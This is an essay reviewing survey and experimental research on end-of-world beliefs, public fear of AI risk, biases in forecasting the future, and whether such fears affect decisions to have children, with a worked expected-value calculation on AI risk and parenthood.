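*End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) treats belief in an apocalypse as several separate beliefs. The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues developed a 25-item questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. In mid-2025 they used it to survey 1,409 Americans. They preregistered this survey, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

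*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of Americans expected the world to end within their lifetime. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction by this, some the collapse of civilisation, and some the destruction of the Earth by a comet or solar flare. Others expect a transformation that leads to utopia. Because the 28.9% includes people who expect the opposite of a dystopia, it is not an estimate of how many Americans expect one.

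The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme measures against it: spending 10% of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

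| Dimension | What high scorers believe | How they differed from low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The end will come soon | Saw the risk as more severe and gave extreme measures more support |
| Human causes | People will bring it about | Saw the risk as more severe and gave extreme measures more support |
| Divine causes | God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Gave extreme measures less support |
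| Personal control | Their own actions can affect it | Tolerated more risk and gave extreme measures more support |
| Emotional tone | It will turn out to be a good thing | Tolerated more risk and gave extreme measures more support |

StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. The first figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 (the square root of 0.15), which is substantial for a survey of attitudes but leaves 85% of the variation unexplained. Both figures are for the five beliefs combined, so they don't show which belief matters most.

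In this survey, people who expected the end soon wanted more done. In *What could be?*, a study of how people imagine ideal societies, some participants who were asked to describe a utopia described a future they did not want. These "dystopian thinkers" were angrier than others but less inclined to join in collective action. The two results may be compatible, because a person can want the government to spend a tenth of GDP on a problem without wanting to protest about it.

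Billet's survey cannot show that end-of-world beliefs cause any of these attitudes. The attitudes may instead lead to the beliefs, as when someone who considers nuclear war a severe risk concludes that the end is near. Some of the overlap is also almost true by definition, since a person who expects humans to destroy the world will rate man-made threats as serious. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that the links remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories. This makes it less likely that general anxiety or extremism fully explains the links, but some other trait still could.

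The researchers could not explain why people who welcome the end would support drastic action against global risks. The reason may partly be that the measures included martial law and revolution, which would themselves upend society and so might appeal to someone who expects a better world to follow.

The survey also provides little evidence about AI in particular. Only about a fifth of the participants, roughly 280 people, answered questions about technological risks, and that category included disinformation.

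### Personality and fear of AI

*P(doom) versus AI optimism* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a June 2023 survey of 402 American adults about AI, their personality and their social lives. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world." Lonely people and those high in neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious and upset) took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale effects. People who were agreeable (warm and cooperative), socially confident or comfortable with technology took a more favourable view.

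*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the direction of these links but not their strength. The links may also have little to do with AI, since an anxious person may worry more about crime, illness and the economy too.

Young Americans have become much more worried about AI since 2021. Personality may explain why some people worry more than others, but it is a poor explanation for this rise, because nothing suggests that young Americans became more neurotic or lonely fast enough to produce it.

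A smaller study, *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Those who feared the singularity more had less favourable attitudes to AI, with a correlation of −0.30. General feelings about the singularity, such as optimism, correlated more strongly with attitudes, at 0.57. Women reported somewhat more fear than men. The study found no difference by political views, but 82% of participants placed themselves between the far left and the centre, so it was unlikely to detect one.

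Coelho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which fear and general feelings both shape the consequences people expect, and these in turn shape attitudes to AI. In this model, people with more fear like AI more once their general feelings are held constant, which is the reverse of the simple correlation. The most likely reason is that the two scales measure much the same thing and 159 people are too few to separate them. The simple correlations are safer to use, but they don't show whether fear of the singularity makes people dislike AI or the other way round.

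### Why society's future looks worse than one's own

Some habits of thought affect nearly everyone's expectations, anxious or not. In *Staying positive in a dystopian future* (Shrikanth and colleagues, 2018), Americans listed events they were looking forward to or worried about. They thought of more good events than bad in their own future, but more bad than good in their country's. Other researchers have found that people in Canada, Britain, France and Turkey also show pessimism about their country's future.

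People's optimism about their own future is less stable than their pessimism about their nation's. For *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation*, Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang (2022) asked 912 Americans and Britons at the start of the Covid-19 lockdowns to list good and bad events in their own future and their nation's, with one minute for each list. On average, participants listed 3.08 good events and 3.21 bad ones in their own future, so the usual optimism had gone. They were also pessimistic about their nation's future, as was a second sample two years later.

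China is an exception. Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright*, asked some participants to imagine events in their own future and others events in China's. For events 10 to 15 years away, adults rated their own at 5.74 on a seven-point scale from very negative to very positive, and the country's at 5.79. People are evidently not innately pessimistic about their country. Earlier researchers attributed Chinese optimism about the country to strong national identity, satisfaction with the state of the country and positive news coverage.

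Where people are more hopeful about their own future than their country's, either expectation could be the mistaken one. If most people are right to expect good lives, the country probably won't do very badly, because its future consists largely of their lives. But they could equally be right about the country and wrong about themselves. People may also list a war as a worry while thinking it unlikely, so the events they list are not necessarily forecasts.

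*Collectives Closer to the Self Are Anticipated to Have a Brighter Future* (Berntsen and Rubin, 2024) found that people are more hopeful about the future of groups they feel close to. Prospective parents might therefore expect their own child to do well even if they expect the child's generation to do badly.

### The illusion of moral decline

People also tend to believe that others are becoming less kind and honest. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions on the subject that 220,772 Americans answered between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined. Surveys in 59 other countries gave a similar result.

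If people had become less kind, survey respondents should have reported worse treatment by others over the decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about how people treat one another that pollsters had repeated over at least ten years, such as whether respondents had been mugged or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. The year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers. Americans reported about the same amount of kindness throughout, even though they said it was declining.

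Their explanation combines two biases. People notice strangers' bad behaviour more than their good behaviour, and the news reports plenty of the bad, so the present looks grim. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If both biases are at work, the illusion should be weaker when people judge those they know well or times before they were born, and it was. Participants thought people they knew had become kinder over 15 years. When they rated people in general at different dates, they saw no decline before the year they were born.

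These tests make the explanation plausible but do not prove it. The illusion is about the past, and someone who is wrong about the past 50 years could still be right about the next 50. It affects expectations of AI only if people predict the future by extending a decline that never happened. The belief that people are already getting worse is a bad reason to expect AI to ruin society, but Carlsmith's argument and the one about gradual disempowerment do not rely on that belief.

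### Bad news and vivid scenes

Readers click more often on negative headlines, which gives editors a steady reason to prefer them. Claire Robertson and colleagues, in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), analysed about 105,000 versions of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the share of people who clicked by 2.3%, a small effect for a single headline.

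Events that come to mind easily seem more likely. In a 1973 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants thought that letters such as K appear more often at the start of English words than as the third letter. The reverse is true, but words that begin with K are easier to think of.

For AI, this bias could work in either direction. Films have given people clear pictures of killer robots, so they may overestimate the chance of a violent takeover and worry too much about extinction. They may underestimate the chance of a dystopia in which people live comfortably but slowly lose their influence, because it is harder to picture.

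Coelho and colleagues suggest that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* make people see AI as malevolent, but their survey did not test this. Comparing fans of such films with other people would not show whether the films cause this view, because people who already fear AI may be drawn to them. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch different films, ask them about AI afterwards, and ask again some weeks later to see whether any effect lasts.

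### Experiments on persuasion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The three experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

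The headlines about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
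| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 remained significant. The only large decrease, in the rating of impact, just missed the threshold and did not recur in the third experiment. So the title slightly overstates the findings, but if existential warnings distract individual readers from present harms, the effect is probably small. Participants in every group also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

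The experiments do not show whether such warnings distract institutions. Readers can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers the concern about distraction by arguing that existential warnings can strengthen the case for regulating AI now, and that rules on current harms may also reduce the larger risks.

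Hopeful messages can also change people's views of AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta showed some of their 2,142 American participants positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. These participants became more optimistic about that effect, more willing to subsidise AI and less willing to regulate it.

In March 2026, Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares surveyed the audience before and after an event about Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

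Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
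| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event had no control group, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of attending. People may feel they ought to agree with a speaker after listening for an hour, even in an anonymous poll, and newcomers may feel this most. Those who left early or skipped the second survey may have been the least convinced. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, though readers can judge the result from the published figures. Kestin and Soares could have addressed part of the problem by randomly selecting half of the audience to answer the second survey before the talk. They would also have had to contact people weeks later to learn whether the change lasted.

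The small fall in the experts' estimates comes from two of ten people, so it isn't evidence that knowledge makes people calmer. The rise in the newcomers' estimates is more interesting, but it doesn't show that their new estimates were better, because people hearing a strong case for the first time often move towards it, whether or not it is sound. In AI Impacts' experiment, where counterarguments appeared directly below, people moved away from the argument.

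### Whether a psychological cause discredits a belief

Critics often explain why people fear AI and conclude from this that the fear is unfounded. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records speakers who attribute the fear to fiction and culture, and one who attributes it to male status anxiety. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how public debate handles risk, discusses a Washington Post article in which critics said that claims of existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research".

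Such explanations may be correct, but a belief can have an unflattering cause and still be true. A man might check his smoke alarm only because he is neurotic and find that the battery is dead. If someone would hold a belief regardless of the facts, his holding it is not evidence for or against it.

The difference shows up in numbers. Omar, an invented example, gives a lasting dystopia a 10% chance. His sister expects one, and he trusts her judgement. He thinks there is a 60% chance that she would expect a dystopia if one were coming, and a 20% chance that she would if it were not. Her opinion should raise his estimate to 25%:

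(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

Omar then learns that his sister is anxious about everything and would have been 60% likely to expect a dystopia whether or not one was coming. Her opinion is therefore not evidence either way, so his estimate returns to 10%. It does not fall below 10%, because learning about her anxiety taught him nothing about AI.

Optimism has psychological causes too. People usually imagine more good than bad in their own future, and enjoy doing so. In Wang and colleagues' study, those who imagined happier personal futures also reported greater wellbeing, which may give people a motive to be hopeful whatever the evidence. Employees of AI companies have salaries and shares that depend on AI turning out well, and some safety researchers have careers that depend on its being dangerous. Many people also trust that life will go on much as it has, because that is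 what they have experienced and can most easily picture. This habit produces good forecasts in most years and very bad ones when something new happens. In *Why They Disagree*, some pessimists make their own version of the critics' argument, claiming that researchers deny the risks because they find them too unsettling.

A psychological cause doesn't make a belief false. The belief that AI will lead to a dystopia and the belief that it won't can both have psychological causes, yet one of them must be true. Anyone who dismisses pessimists as anxious should therefore be as ready to dismiss optimists as complacent, and would still need evidence to tell who is right.

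Psychological causes do matter when a person's judgement is the only evidence for a forecast. A p(doom) of 20% given without an argument deserves less weight if the person giving it is habitually gloomy or cheerful, or would lose money by giving a different number. Carlsmith, by contrast, gives six premises that readers can check without knowing anything about his temperament.

People can apply the same test to themselves by writing down an estimate every month. The estimate may rise after a lonely week or a frightening film and fall after a holiday, even though nothing relevant has happened. If so, the average would be a better basis for a decision than the most recent estimate.

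## Whether fear of the future changes how many children people have

Fear of the future can affect how many children people have, whether or not it is well founded. Many people without children mention the state of the world when pollsters ask for their reasons. It is harder to show that they would have had children if they had been more hopeful, and there is very little evidence of any kind on the effect of fears about AI.

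### The reasons people give

In 2024 Pew surveyed 770 Americans aged 18 to 49 who had no children and thought they were unlikely to have any. It asked whether each of ten possible reasons was a major reason, a minor one or not a reason. NewsNation's *Why no children?* reports that 57% said they just didn't want children. Concerns about the state of the world were a major reason for 38%. Fortune's *Why aren't millennials and Gen Z having kids?* (2024) reports that 36% said they couldn't afford a child, three times the share among childless people aged 50 and over.

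In *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to* (2026), the sociologist Philip Cohen reanalysed the answers to see which reasons people gave together. He found that 40% of respondents gave the state of the world, the environment or both as a major reason, but only 1.3%, about ten people, gave no other major reason. Another 14.5% gave only reasons that amount to not wanting children, such as preferring to focus on a job or other interests. Of those who cited the world or the environment, 82% also gave a reason of that kind. Cohen concludes that environmental worry has little independent influence on the decision not to have children.

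The other 18% of the worried group make up about 7% of the whole sample. They are the most likely to want children but to have decided against them out of fear. Fear may have deterred others too, because it can also make people stop wanting children. A woman who stopped wanting a child after reading about climate change or AI would give the same two reasons as a woman who never wanted children and also dislikes the state of the world, so Pew's data can't be used to distinguish them.

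Cohen adds that these are reasons for having no children at all. Most of the fall in birth rates comes from other changes, such as people having one child instead of two.

In surveys in other countries, people cite money most often. In 2025 the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) and YouGov asked people in 14 countries why they had fewer children than they wanted. Global Issues' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025) reports that 39% cited money, 21% job insecurity, and 19% fears about the future, including climate change and war.

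In 2026 UNFPA surveyed 108,926 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (UNFPA, 2026) reports that 88% thought financial security was important for feeling ready to become a parent, and 87% said the same of stable employment. Economic and housing constraints were rated an important barrier to having children by 72%. UNFPA warns that the sample does not represent any country's population. Nearly everyone can also be expected to consider money important, so the figures don't measure how many people would have a child if they had more of it.

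There seems to be no good figure for how many people have decided against having children because of AI. Pew did not include AI in its list of reasons for not having children, and UNFPA's summaries of its survey do not mention AI. Someone who feared AI could have told Pew that the state of the world was a major reason, but so could someone thinking of wars or politics.

### Why stated reasons mislead

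Pew asked these questions only of people who did not expect to have children, so its results can't show whether they worry more than people who do expect to. *Young people still value partnership and parenthood* (Beltran-Trejo, 2026) reports that over three-quarters of respondents to UNFPA's survey were worried about conflict and security risks, and as many were worried about economic insecurity. Most respondents already had children, according to UNFPA's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026). Two-thirds also felt positive about the future. Worries that most parents share can't by themselves explain why other people remain childless.

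The answers also depend heavily on the question and the sample. In April 2026, the finance company Credit Karma had Harris Poll survey 629 Americans aged 18 to 45 who didn't want any children, or any more. Philomath News reports that only 10% gave "simply not wanting children" as a reason, compared with Pew's 57%. Harris's sample included parents, which may account for part of the gap.

People often have several motives for having children or not, and may not know which one was decisive. NIDI's *The ambivalent childbearing motivations among young adults* describes a survey in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Norway that measured the attractions and drawbacks of parenthood separately. Many young adults felt both strongly. A modest extra worry might change their decision, but so might a pay rise or a friend having a baby.

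In *Why So Few Babies?* (Economic Hardship Reporting Project, 2026), the journalist Anna Louie Sussman describes Raleigh Rivera and her husband, an American couple who had planned to start trying for a child in 2025. They put it off because of wildfires, immigration policy and a sense that nothing was predictable. By April 2026 several of Rivera's friends were pregnant, the couple had found a house near her parents, and they had decided to go ahead, though Rivera still expected it to be "really scary". A pollster who called in 2025 would have recorded the state of the world as her reason for waiting, but the couple changed their minds while still afraid.

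Plans are also an imperfect guide to births. Pew Research Center compared surveys of the same generation of American women at different ages. They had or planned an average of 2.4 children at ages 20 to 24 and 2.5 at 30 to 34, but had given birth to an average of 1.9 by 40 to 44. Presumably, many had not found a partner in time or had trouble conceiving. A fear that changes how many children people plan to have may therefore change how many they have by a different amount.

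### Experiments with imagined futures

In a factorial survey experiment, researchers describe an invented couple, life or future, vary its details at random, and ask respondents to rate it rather than explain their reasons. If ratings are higher when the description includes a stable job, the job must be the cause, because it was included at random.

Kurowska, Matysiak and Grabowska (2025), in *Beyond Usual Suspects*, used this method in Poland, where women have fewer than 1.2 children on average. In November 2024 they showed 1,337 people aged 20 to 35, with no children or one child, four imagined futures each. In each future, each of six conditions either stayed as it was or improved a great deal. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 whether they themselves would have a child, or another child, in that future. The table gives the average number of points each improvement added.

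| Improvement | Childless women | Mothers | Childless men | Fathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of a stable, well-paid job | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Chances of buying a home | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Access to good, affordable childcare | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Men's share of childcare and housework | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Slower climate change | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
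| Legal abortion for incurable fetal defects | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Slower climate change made childless women somewhat more willing to have a child, but the effect was only slightly more than a third the size of the effect of better job prospects. For childless men, the effects of climate change and of men's housework were too small to distinguish from zero.

These results suggest that large, distant dangers matter less to most people than work and housing. However, respondents may have doubted that climate change would slow, or thought that even slower change would bring a frightening amount of warming. Kurowska and colleagues also tested only improvements. People who react mildly to good news about the planet might react more strongly to bad news, such as a warning about AI.

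*Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities* (Kearney, Wilson and Barson, 2026) surveyed 7,975 Americans aged 25 to 45 in the summer of 2026. Respondents rated how satisfying life would be for invented people who differed in whether they had a fulfilling relationship, children, a fulfilling career, ample money and a home. Never-married, childless respondents aged 25 to 34 thought each of the other four added much more to a life than children did, and that children made a life worse if it lacked a fulfilling relationship. Married and formerly married respondents with children thought children made a life better, either because parenthood had changed their minds or because people who value children are more likely to have them.

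Neither experiment mentioned AI or any risk of catastrophe. Researchers could easily adapt the Polish design by describing futures in which AI takes many jobs, helps a government watch everyone, or has a 1% or 10% chance of killing everyone. Daniele Vignoli, a demographer at the University of Florence, and his colleagues found in a 2022 laboratory experiment that accounts of the economic future can change people's plans for children, so descriptions of a future with AI might too.

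### Climate change, nuclear war and overpopulation

Researchers have studied climate anxiety much more than fear of AI. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children. Many of them were ten years or more from having to decide. A 2023 review by Hope Dillarstone and colleagues found that in 12 of 13 studies, people more concerned about climate change wanted fewer children or felt less positive about having them.

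Kurowska and colleagues point out that many such studies used narrow samples, such as university students or people already alarmed about the climate. The link may also have other causes. Kearney and colleagues found that religious and conservative Americans are much more interested in having children. Liberals tend to worry more about the climate. They now worry more about AI too, so a study might show that people who fear AI have fewer children than others even if the fear had no effect on them.

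Long-term studies can show whether worried people go on to have fewer children. In Britain, Ben Lockwood, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald found that people with no commitment to a green way of life were about 60% more likely to have a child over the following years than deeply committed environmentalists. The difference may reflect general values more than fear. The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Trust in institutions shaping young Australians' plans to have children* draws on a study that has followed the same people since childhood. At ages 19 to 24, 71% hoped to have children, and participants' plans were linked to their trust in institutions and their concern about the economy and the environment. Researchers will later be able to see which participants become parents.

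Even if climate anxiety were proven to change how many children people have, fear of AI might not have the same effect. Some people avoid having children because they fear a child would suffer in a hotter world, and others because another person would add to emissions. Only the first motive has a close equivalent for AI, since having a baby does not make an AI takeover more likely.

Nuclear war is a better parallel in that respect, but its effect on birth rates is hard to judge from dates alone. American birth rates peaked in 1957, at about 3.7 children per woman, when schoolchildren were practising hiding under their desks from Soviet bombs. They had fallen to about 1.7 by 1976, after relations with the Soviet Union had improved. Fear of the bomb did not prevent the baby boom, but it might have made it smaller. Rising wages and early marriage were pushing births up at the same time and could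 have hidden the effect.

The same difficulty applies to the fear of overpopulation. The columnist Clarence Page (2026), in *Family planning in an age of anxiety*, recalls that everybody seemed to be talking about Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* when he was in college. American birth rates did fall after the book appeared in 1968, but they had already been falling for a decade, and the contraceptive pill had been available since 1960. To isolate the effect of either fear, researchers would need to compare the number of children born to frightened people and to otherwise similar people who were not frightened.

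### A decline that began before fear of AI

Fear of AI cannot have caused most of the recent fall in births, because the fall began years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. American births have dropped by about 23% since 2007. Among Americans under 50 without children, the share who said they were unlikely ever to have any had already risen from 37% in 2018 to 44% in 2021, and it reached 47% in 2023.

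Sussman attributes much of the decline to uncertainty, arguing that young people in many countries have come to see the future as too unpredictable for a lifelong commitment. Births in the Nordic countries fell after the 2008 financial crisis and kept falling when their economies recovered, although family benefits had hardly changed. She counts AI among the causes of this uncertainty, along with climate change, housing costs and politics. One of the people she interviewed, 28-year-old Clare Zakowski, worries about AI's effect on society but also about misogyny online, and has given up a stressful search for better-paid work. It is hard to say how much AI contributes to her hesitation.

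The theory is plausible but hard to test, because almost any problem can count as uncertainty. The demographers Sussman interviewed accept that they need better measures. The large international Generations and Gender Survey now includes questions about how worried people are about climate change, unemployment and war.

Low birth rates also have other explanations. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) argues that parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms have changed and people have gained other ways to spend their time and money. *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?* (Bradley, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that American women have had more medical difficulty having children with each generation since the baby boomers, but that the desire for children has fallen dramatically only in Generation Z. Fear of AI might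 contribute to that fall, but so might smartphones and the pandemic, which Generation Z also grew up with.

### Dread of catastrophe

AI could still reduce future births, most directly if people decide against having children because they expect extinction or a dystopia. Whether that fear justifies the choice is a separate question.

Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as a top issue. If the same share of prospective parents care about AI that much, and they have half as many children as they otherwise would, total births would fall by 3%. This rough estimate is probably too high, since some people who name AI as a top issue are thinking of jobs or electricity bills. The effect could become larger if the fear spread, or if people who dreaded AI persuaded their friends to delay having children.

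Fear is also likely to affect some groups much more than others. People who work on AI safety tend to be more worried than most and think about the risk every day, so fear could noticeably affect births among them but hardly show up in national statistics.

### Insecurity about jobs

The evidence that insecure work reduces births is much stronger. Kurowska and colleagues cite European and American studies in which people who were unemployed or on temporary contracts were less likely to have children. Births also tended to fall in regions with many industries that are easy to automate, such as car manufacturing.

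AI could change how many children people have before it takes anyone's job. Sussman describes a study by Vignoli and colleagues in which people's view of their prospects influenced the decision to become a parent as much as their current job did. Those prospects included whether they could find similar pay if they lost their job. McClain and Park found that young Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in the country as a whole, but did not ask them about children. Some may still expect to keep their own jobs and plan their families on that basis.

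Parents may also worry about whether their children will find work. Subhash Kak, a professor at Oklahoma State University, predicts that birth rates will plunge because people will not want children destined for unemployment (Mind Matters, 2025). This is speculation, and parents in the past often had children without knowing what jobs would exist in twenty years.

In *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (2025), the economist Alícia Adserà expects AI to affect births differently from earlier automation. Industrial robots mostly replaced men without degrees, who then became less likely to marry. AI affects office work, and women and educated workers are more likely to hold jobs exposed to it. Many of those jobs could become more productive and better paid, however. Adserà therefore thinks AI could raise or lower births overall. For example, it might allow more parents to work from home,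 or it might let employers monitor them at all hours.

AI might also reduce the work of running a home. Adserà cites a survey in which 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain estimated that 44% of the time people spend on housework could be automated within ten years, but only 28% of the time they spend on care. The Polish experiment suggests that help with either could make mothers more willing to have a second child. But looking after small children is a large part of a parent's work and one of the hardest parts to automate. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, the pronatalist writer Daniel Hess observes that AI can solve unsolved mathematical problems but cannot babysit.

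### Substitutes for human company

AI companions could lower births even among people who are optimistic about the future, if they spend time with a chatbot instead of looking for a partner. Kearney and colleagues' results suggest this could matter, because young childless people thought having a child without a good relationship made life worse. In UNFPA's survey, a quarter of people aged 25 to 39 who wanted to marry or live with a partner were single and not dating.

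So far there is little sign that chatbots are keeping people single. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* reports a survey of 2,000 Americans under 40 in which 1% said they had an AI friend. Among those who were neither married nor living with a partner, 7% were open to a romantic relationship with an AI. Some of these people would probably have stayed single anyway, and a lonely person might use a chatbot because dating has failed. A study would have to follow single people for several years to find out whether those who take up AI companions are less likely to find a human partner than similar people who don't.

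AI also helps some couples meet and conceive. Dating apps use it to suggest matches, and Adserà cites research from Germany that found highly educated women were more likely to marry if they looked for a partner online. Clinics are beginning to use AI to choose embryos and plan fertility treatment. If this makes treatment cheaper and more successful, more people who want children will be able to have them. Where neither governments nor insurers pay, Adserà expects wealthier couples to benefit most.

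## Whether the risk is a reason not to have a child

People may fear that AI will cut a future child's otherwise good life short, or that it will make the child's life not worth living, meaning that the bad in it outweighs the good for the person living it. The second possibility is a much stronger reason not to have a child, but most discussion of AI and parenthood is about early death.

### A good life cut short

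Julia Wise, a parent who writes about effective altruism, argues in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (Wise, 2024) that it is better to live a reasonably happy life and die early than never to be born. Most children seem to her to enjoy themselves from about the age of one, so she thinks even 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

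Her children's answer is weak evidence, because happy children with loving parents would likely give it. The argument itself is stronger. If a six-year-old enjoys a day at the beach, a disaster ten years later doesn't make that day worse. *Should you have children*, a summary of discussions on LessWrong from 2010 to 2024, describes a prospective parent who asked in 2022 whether the happiness of a child who would die young might be "fundamentally false and devoid of meaning". Others replied that children live in the moment and that everyone's life ends eventually.

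Some people still think it wrong to start a life that will probably be short. Readers disagreed about this in replies to Nikola Jurkovic's essay *Mourning a life without AI* (2025). Jurkovic thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years. One reader, who opposes having children in general, wrote that nobody sets out to have a child they know will die of cancer at ten. This reader thought a child would feel like the victim of a cruel joke on learning that their parents had never expected them to reach a first kiss or a driving lesson. Another reader would have wanted to be born even if their parents had known they would die at ten.

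The comparison with cancer fits Jurkovic's forecast better than it fits most people's. Parents who put the risk at 10% expect their child to grow up, as parents did when disease killed about half of all children before age 15.

Wise says her argument assumes that the worst outcome is death. She has not thought through "some kind of dystopia or torture scenario", finds it very difficult to think about, and advises anyone who is undecided to think about it more. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz did not address that possibility either when he advised worried people in 2023 to have children anyway, because he would rather exist for a while than never exist. One question raised in the summary of the forum debates is whether he would say the same of any existence, however bad.

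### A rough calculation

One way to include dystopia is to give each kind of life a number. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 80 points, about one for each year, and a life that ends at 15 is worth 15. A life worth −80 is as bad as an ordinary life is good, and one worth −800 is ten times as bad. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills the child at 15, a chance *d* of a dystopian life worth *V*, and otherwise an ordinary life, the child's expected welfare is:

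0.1 × 15 + *d* × *V* + (0.9 − *d*) × 80 = 73.5 − *d* × (80 − *V*)

If *V* is −80, this stays above zero as long as the chance of a dystopian life is below 73.5/160, or 46%. If *V* is −800, the limit is 73.5/880, or 8.4%. Changing the chance of an early death moves these limits less than one might expect:

| Chance of death at 15 | Limit if a dystopian life is worth −80 | Limit if it is worth −800 |
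|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 46% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 30% | 5.4% |

Even with a 50% chance of extinction, the expected value of a child's life is positive unless there is also a substantial chance that the life would be terrible. So p(doom) is a poor guide to whether to have a child.

Every number in the calculation is open to dispute. Someone who thinks the tragedy of dying at 15 outweighs the 15 good years might score that life at −20, which lowers the first limit only from 46% to 44%. The calculation also leaves out the chance that AI makes life much better. Adding a 20% chance of a life worth 150, and reducing the chance of an ordinary life by the same amount, would raise the two limits to 55% and 9.9%.

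The value of a dystopian life matters far more, and nobody knows how to measure it. One of Jurkovic's readers would refuse a 99.99% chance of utopia if it came with any chance of a thousand years of torture. On this view, no finite amount of happiness could outweigh that risk. But a rule against accepting any chance of extreme suffering would also have forbidden having children in every earlier century, since any child might have been tortured or developed an agonising disease.

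### Dystopias in which life is still worth living

The relevant risk is that this particular child's life will not be worth living, and the chance of that may be much lower than the chance of a dystopia. A child born into a comfortable dystopia might have no say in humanity's future but still have friends, a happy marriage and absorbing hobbies. Many people who lived under twentieth-century dictatorships fell in love, raised families and were glad to be alive, although others spent years in labour camps.

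Nadia, the invented respondent, sees a 20% chance of a dystopia. If one in five people in a dystopia had lives not worth living, her child would have a 4% chance of such a life, which is below both limits in the main example. If everyone in a dystopia had a life worth −800, her 20% would be far above the limit. She would need to think about what daily life in a dystopia would be like before she could use her estimate to help decide whether to have a child.

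Losing the chance of a career doesn't make a life worthless either. *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a LessWrong discussion from December 2023, began with a post by Yudkowsky asking whether the last child who would ever be able to get intellectual work had already been born, perhaps in 2016 or 2020. One participant replied that parents already accept a similar risk, since any child might have an intellectual disability, and that people who would love such a child are ready for one who grows up alongside smarter machines. This is a good answer to the fear that a child will be outclassed, but it is less convincing if the fear is that a state will stop feeding people it doesn't need.

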